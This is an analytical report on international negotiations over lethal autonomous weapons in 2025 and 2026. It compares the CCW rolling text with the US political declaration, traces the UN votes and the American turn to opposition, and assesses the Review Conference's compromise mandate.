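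Russia accepted the phrase more readily. Its delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law, but said that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves, which would let a government endorse human control without changing anything it does.

### The same subject in the declaration

The declaration's closest measure is training people to make "context-informed judgments". Other measures address defined uses, learning systems and deactivation. The table compares these measures with the December 2025 text, the fullest statement of what human judgment and control might involve. Both documents mostly use "should".

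| | Rolling text, December 2025 | Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of people | A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command, and those responsible can anticipate and control the effects | Trained users and approvers make informed judgments |
| Limits on an operation | Restrict types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Each system has well-defined uses; no limits for a particular operation |
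| Changes during a mission | The system cannot significantly alter its mission parameters without human intervention | States check that a learning system keeps its critical safety features |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself | Deactivation is one example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Permitted targets | Military objects, within a defined perimeter | Whatever the state's existing obligations allow |

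Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to destroy air-defence radars. Under the declaration, the commander should know how often the drones mistake other equipment for radars, and the military should have tested them for this use. There should also be some safeguard against failure. The commander could then let the drones search anywhere within their range until they run out of fuel.

Under the December text, the commander should also set the area, the length of the search and the number of attacks the drones may make on their own. If the drones' software learned that supply trucks tend to park near radars, it would not be allowed to add trucks to the list of targets for that reason. If headquarters called off the operation, someone would need to be able to deactivate the drones in time, or the drones would need to disable themselves.

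The United States could correctly reply that the law already obliges commanders to limit an attack whose effects they cannot foresee. Its own draft articles mention such limits as ways to comply. The practical distance between the American position and the December text was therefore smaller than the argument over "control" suggests. But existing law leaves each commander to work out which limits are enough, and investigators would have something more definite to check if a text named them.

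The final report kept less of this. France's list of missing elements included limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice.

The declaration covers some systems that the rolling text leaves out. If software recommends a target and an officer then orders the strike, a human has selected the target, so the weapon falls outside the Geneva definition. The officer may still trust the recommendation too readily, and the declaration's training measure addresses that risk. The declaration complements a treaty on autonomous weapons by covering such systems, but it would be a weak substitute for that treaty in regulating the drones.

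### The call for negotiations and the last session

On 5 September 2025, the last day of that month's session, 42 states called in a joint statement for negotiations on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025), submitted in November on behalf of 42 CCW parties, calls the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and says that governments could settle the remaining differences during the negotiations.

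Seventeen of the 42 belong to NATO, including France, Germany and Italy. None had sponsored the American draft articles in 2023. Austria, France, Germany and Portugal, all among the 42, are endorsers of the declaration.

Support grew to more than 70 states during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined the call. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among the supporters, just over half of the 128 parties and well short of consensus.

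The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Most of the first governments to comment on the revised draft of 3 September could accept it. South Korea said the group had reached its destination, and Canada was willing to accept the text as it stood. Switzerland called it a "possible landing zone" but also the minimum needed to move forward, and warned against further deletions.

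Diplomats told Reuters that the United States and Russia nevertheless proposed late changes and deletions. Washington had also formally approached at least six governments for support on the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that the Americans were trying to reach consensus. That is plausible, because a government that only wanted the talks to fail could simply have withheld its consent. On the Friday evening the chair stopped the clock and moved the meeting to another room, where the group adopted its report by consensus.

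The report recommends that the November 2026 Review Conference endorse the elements, again without prejudging the nature of the instrument, and decide by consensus on the group's future work. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report understated progress but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

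Governments set out what they wanted next at the preparatory meeting a week later.

| State | View of the agreed report | Next step it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | "Quite below our expectations", but a solid basis | A mandate to negotiate a protocol |
| United Kingdom | "A significant milestone" | A new CCW mandate with broad support |
| United States | A "collective success" | Several more years of work on how existing law applies |
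| Russia | Welcome, but no case for new restrictions | A new mandate for the expert group as a forum for discussion |
| China | Welcome | A "mutually acceptable mandate", by consensus |

The American delegate did not rule out an instrument, but said that developing one would take more detailed legal and technical work than before. The delegate suggested holding more sessions each year and forming specialist subgroups. The delegate also suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons, which would inform an instrument and build confidence in the meantime. India also wanted such exchanges. The declaration's endorsers already met to share practice, although the American delegate did not mention the declaration.

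Governments can do more expert work during negotiations, as the 42 had proposed, and it could well improve a treaty, since reviews of modified software are technically difficult. Austria said that another mandate for discussion would settle none of the outstanding issues. Panama suggested that if the parties did adopt one, the group should meet for no more than five days.

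## The American turn to opposition, October 2025 to November 2026

On 23 October 2025 the American delegate told the First Committee that the year's sessions in Geneva had brought "significant progress in reaching consensus on complex topics". According to the United States' *Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2025), the delegate called the expert group "the best forum" for work on autonomous weapons, thanked Czechia for joining ten other states in endorsing the draft articles, and invited more to follow. The United States still held its 2023 position, with the expert group as the forum and the draft articles as the preferred text. Two weeks later it voted against the Assembly's third resolution on autonomous weapons.

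### Resolution 80/57

Austria and 20 other states submitted the UN General Assembly draft resolution of 14 October. The First Committee adopted it on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The six opponents were Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained.

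Yes votes hardly changed from the 166 cast in 2024, but abstentions fell from 15 to 7. Of the seven states that had switched from yes to abstention in 2024, only Nicaragua and Poland abstained again. Israel went from abstaining to voting no. The United States joined the opponents in the same year that several of its eastern European partners stopped abstaining.

Much of the resolution restates familiar concerns about arms races, escalation and proliferation. The sponsors also included a point the United States often makes, that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances". The dispute was mainly about operative paragraph 3. In the UN General Assembly's published text, it calls on the CCW parties to work towards completing the expert group's elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations".

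The committee kept the paragraph by 135 votes to 5, with 13 abstentions, and the Assembly by 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions. No other paragraph drew as many votes against, according to Reaching Critical Will's tally. Most of the paragraph follows the expert group's mandate, but the clause about negotiations goes further. It sets no date and leaves open whether the instrument must be binding, since governments also negotiate voluntary texts. But a government that votes for it will find it harder to argue later that the expert group should just keep talking.

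The American delegate explained the US vote against the draft on 4 November, two days before the vote took place. The committee's chair had postponed the vote that morning, but the delegate said the United States had already voted, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate said the United States strongly supported the expert group and wanted consensus there on "a future instrument and other measures". It was "deeply concerned" about operative paragraph 3 and a preambular paragraph that praised the rolling text as a significant milestone, because neither reflected what the CCW parties had agreed.

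The objection to paragraph 3 is accurate on the narrow point that the parties had not agreed to aim at negotiations. The objection to the preamble is harder to understand, because the United States had welcomed "significant progress" in the same talks twelve days earlier. Presumably the United States didn't want the Assembly to give the chair's draft a status that the parties had not given it.

The delegate also objected that the sponsors wanted to return to the subject in 2026, before anyone knew the outcome of the CCW's Review Conference, and that the resolution endorsed the New York consultations of May 2025, "which were not helpful". The United States had voted for the resolution that convened those consultations. It may have changed its mind after attending them, but the delegate did not explain why they were unhelpful.

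Russia raised the same points. Its delegate opposed paragraph 3 as an attempt to revise the expert group's mandate, saw "no added value" in the New York consultations and did not want the item on the next year's agenda. The two governments still differed about the aim of the Geneva talks. Russia said existing law needed no modernising for these weapons, while the American delegate spoke of a future instrument. On the resolution, though, the American explanation of 2025 is closer to Russia's than to the American explanation of 2023.

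### Allies with the same concerns

Britain spoke at the same meeting for 15 states, including Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. The 15 included all six governments that had sponsored the draft articles with the United States in May 2023, as well as Czechia, the newest endorser. The states insisted that any negotiations "must take place within the framework of the CCW" and must not prejudge their outcome. They called the expert group the best opportunity for rules that all states could accept.

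These are roughly the American concerns. Yet the 15 thanked Austria for its constructive engagement and supported the call for the expert group to complete its work. None of them voted against the resolution in the Assembly, though Poland and Türkiye abstained. Evidently, a government could want to keep the talks in Geneva and the form of the instrument open without voting no.

India, an even clearer case, had voted against the 2023 resolution and abstained in 2024. In 2025 it voted yes, though it still considered the CCW the appropriate forum. Its explanation of vote acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to accommodate its concerns (India, 2025). It abstained only on the paragraph about human rights law, which it thought outside the committee's subject. India builds and buys advanced weapons and has been wary of a treaty, so its yes vote suggests that the text was not very threatening to a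 government in that position.

The wording of paragraph 3 therefore cannot fully explain the American vote. The change of administration in January 2025 probably explains more of it, since the new administration opposed resolutions across the disarmament agenda, not only the one on autonomous weapons. In the same session, according to the committee's roll calls, the United States cast the only vote against resolutions on the Arms Trade Treaty, the nuclear test ban treaty and environmental norms in arms control. It also voted against the resolution on cluster munitions "after years of abstaining". Its delegate explained that the text criticised states for leaving the treaty, and that a decision to join or leave should be respected as an exercise of sovereignty.

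### The resolution on military AI

The Assembly's separate resolution on AI in the military domain is much closer to the American declaration. The Netherlands and South Korea, which organised the 2023 summit in The Hague, first proposed one in 2024 and brought a new version in 2025. It covers military AI in general and adopts the language of responsible use. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate called responsible use "an exclusively Western approach" and objected to the references to the summits.

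The Dutch delegate described a "gradual step by step approach" without a fixed endpoint. The main new element in 2025 was a plan for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The committee adopted the draft by 163 votes to 5 and the Assembly by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions each time. The United States voted no, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

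The votes on individual paragraphs are more surprising. The United States alone voted against the second preambular paragraph, which, according to the Russian delegate, asserts that human rights law applies to military AI. Russia, India and Israel abstained. In 2023 the United States had voted for a paragraph in the autonomous weapons resolution affirming that human rights law applies to those weapons. The United States abstained on the third paragraph, one of two that Russia had said contained the concept of responsible use, although the American declaration has "responsible" in its title.

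In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, the delegate said that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate said the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology and over American soldiers, and called any attempt to determine the future of AI at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty".

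This exaggerates what the resolution does, since three days of informal exchanges control nothing. The argument is stronger as a concern about what might come later. The sponsors declined to name an endpoint, and their statements do not promise that there will never be a UN regulator. Still, any government could vote against a regulator if one were proposed.

The vote also separated the United States from states that had helped it run the declaration's working groups. Three of the four other states that chaired those groups, Austria, Canada and Portugal, co-sponsored the resolution. So did Australia, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, which had all endorsed the declaration. These governments evidently saw no conflict between an American-led list of practices and a UN discussion of the same subject.

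### The declaration in the American statements of 2025

The American delegate ended the explanation on military AI by welcoming "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". This describes the declaration quite well, but the delegate did not name it. The delegate cited the Pentagon's autonomy policy and ethical principles as proof that the United States set the "gold standard" for military AI. The American submission of 2024 had listed the declaration alongside both.

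The statement of 23 October asks other governments to endorse the draft articles, but it does not mention the declaration either, and neither does the explanation on resolution 80/57. In these three statements, the administration neither withdrew from the declaration nor reaffirmed it.

The omission is weak evidence of what the administration intends. Governments often stop talking about their predecessors' initiatives without formally leaving them, and Vice President Harris had announced the declaration's first endorsers. The administration's reasons for opposing the UN resolution do not apply to the declaration, which has no UN role and no authority over anyone's armed forces. An administration that wanted to discuss military AI outside the UN could use the declaration as written. In practice, however, what the American military has to do to follow the declaration depends on the directive,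 which the White House in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update.

### The vote of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a fourth resolution on autonomous weapons. Magnus Løvold reported that the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. The resolution called for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as quoted in Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

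This is firmer than the 2025 wording, which mentioned negotiations only as something for the future. The sponsors nevertheless gained seven yes votes in committee. The expert group's finished report may have helped. The joint statement Britain read out in 2025 had essentially argued that the group should complete its work before negotiations began, and governments that held this view could now say it had done so.

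By the time of the vote, governments were already arguing about the mandate that the Review Conference would adopt in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference committee on the subject, circulated a slower plan that also provided for a draft protocol, but with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. A protocol to the CCW is a treaty, so both plans would have settled whether the negotiations should produce one, which the expert group's mandate had left open.

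Norway wanted "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", and Egypt wanted a fixed timeframe. Belgium warned that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with current threats. The parties had last adopted a protocol in 2003, on explosive remnants of war. A State Department spokesman, asked about Schialer's plan, said only that the department did not comment on ongoing negotiations.

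### The American proposal of November 2026

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a US working paper of 4 November proposed five more years of work by the expert group, leading to a non-binding instrument. This confirmed the unnamed diplomat's account in September of a harder American position. Washington had earlier said only that it was too early for a treaty, and now it was asking the other parties to work on a voluntary text instead.

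The paper's first argument is that states can adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly as technology and military practice change. This is partly right, since a treaty needs national ratification and may be hard to amend. But the United States wanted five years for a voluntary text, while Schialer had allowed two for a draft protocol, which weakens the argument. Any voluntary text from the CCW would also need consensus, which has been the main cause of delay so far.

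Washington also argued that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the states that ratified it. Every treaty does this, including the CCW's existing protocols. Allied forces may well find it awkward to fight together under different rules, though some already operate this way because the United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I. A voluntary text would avoid the problem only because it would place no new obligation on any state.

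Third, the United States argued that nobody had established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious. It added that appropriate autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities". It concluded that "to hamper responsible innovation" would therefore be contrary to the CCW's humanitarian purposes.

This is a reasonable case against banning all autonomous weapons, but the two-tier approach would not ban them all. A state can regulate a weapon without believing it inherently unlawful, and the CCW already has rules for mines and booby traps on that basis. The American argument would be stronger against the stricter proposals. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, which could rule out a weapon more accurate than the soldier it replaced. Supporters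 of that rule would answer that they also object to a machine deciding to kill a person.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with the two sides far apart. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 states to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots put the number of states supporting such an instrument at 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The coalition's director had told Edwards that only about a dozen states opposed one, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

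The seven states' proposal for negotiations failed because a dozen states opposed it, and under the consensus rule a single objection was enough to block it. Russia had already rejected new restrictions in September. Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, one of the seven, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

The talks overran into Saturday 21 November. The parties then agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The table compares this result with the proposals.

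| | Time allowed | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October 2026 | 25 days of negotiations in 2027 | A draft protocol |
| Schialer, 23 October 2026 | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol |
| United States, 4 November 2026 | Five more years | A non-binding instrument |
| Agreed mandate, 21 November 2026 | Until 2028 | A possible accord, binding or not |

Each side got part of what it wanted. The timetable is close to Schialer's and much shorter than the American one, and the parties did not agree that the result would be voluntary. But removing the word "protocol" also removed the commitment to a treaty, which the seven states and the campaigners had wanted most. The conference decided by consensus, so the United States and Russia did not block the compromise, and neither did Austria and the other supporters of a treaty.

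Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, said that states had agreed it was enough "to just talk about the issue". That is a little harsh, since states were to produce only elements of an instrument under the old mandate, and the new one calls for an accord by a fixed date. But any party can still refuse its consent to the text in 2028.

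Some campaigners accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, while advocacy groups generally put most of the blame on Russia. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much the United States contributed, because a government can let another raise objections they share. Even without Russia, the American proposal would have been an obstacle to a treaty mandate unless Washington had been willing to drop the proposal.

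Before the conference, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute had urged states to use every mechanism "both within and beyond" the CCW process. The votes in New York suggest that a majority in the Assembly might open negotiations there if the Geneva talks failed. But many of the 163 yes votes in October 2026 came from governments that, like Britain and India, want the work to stay in the CCW.
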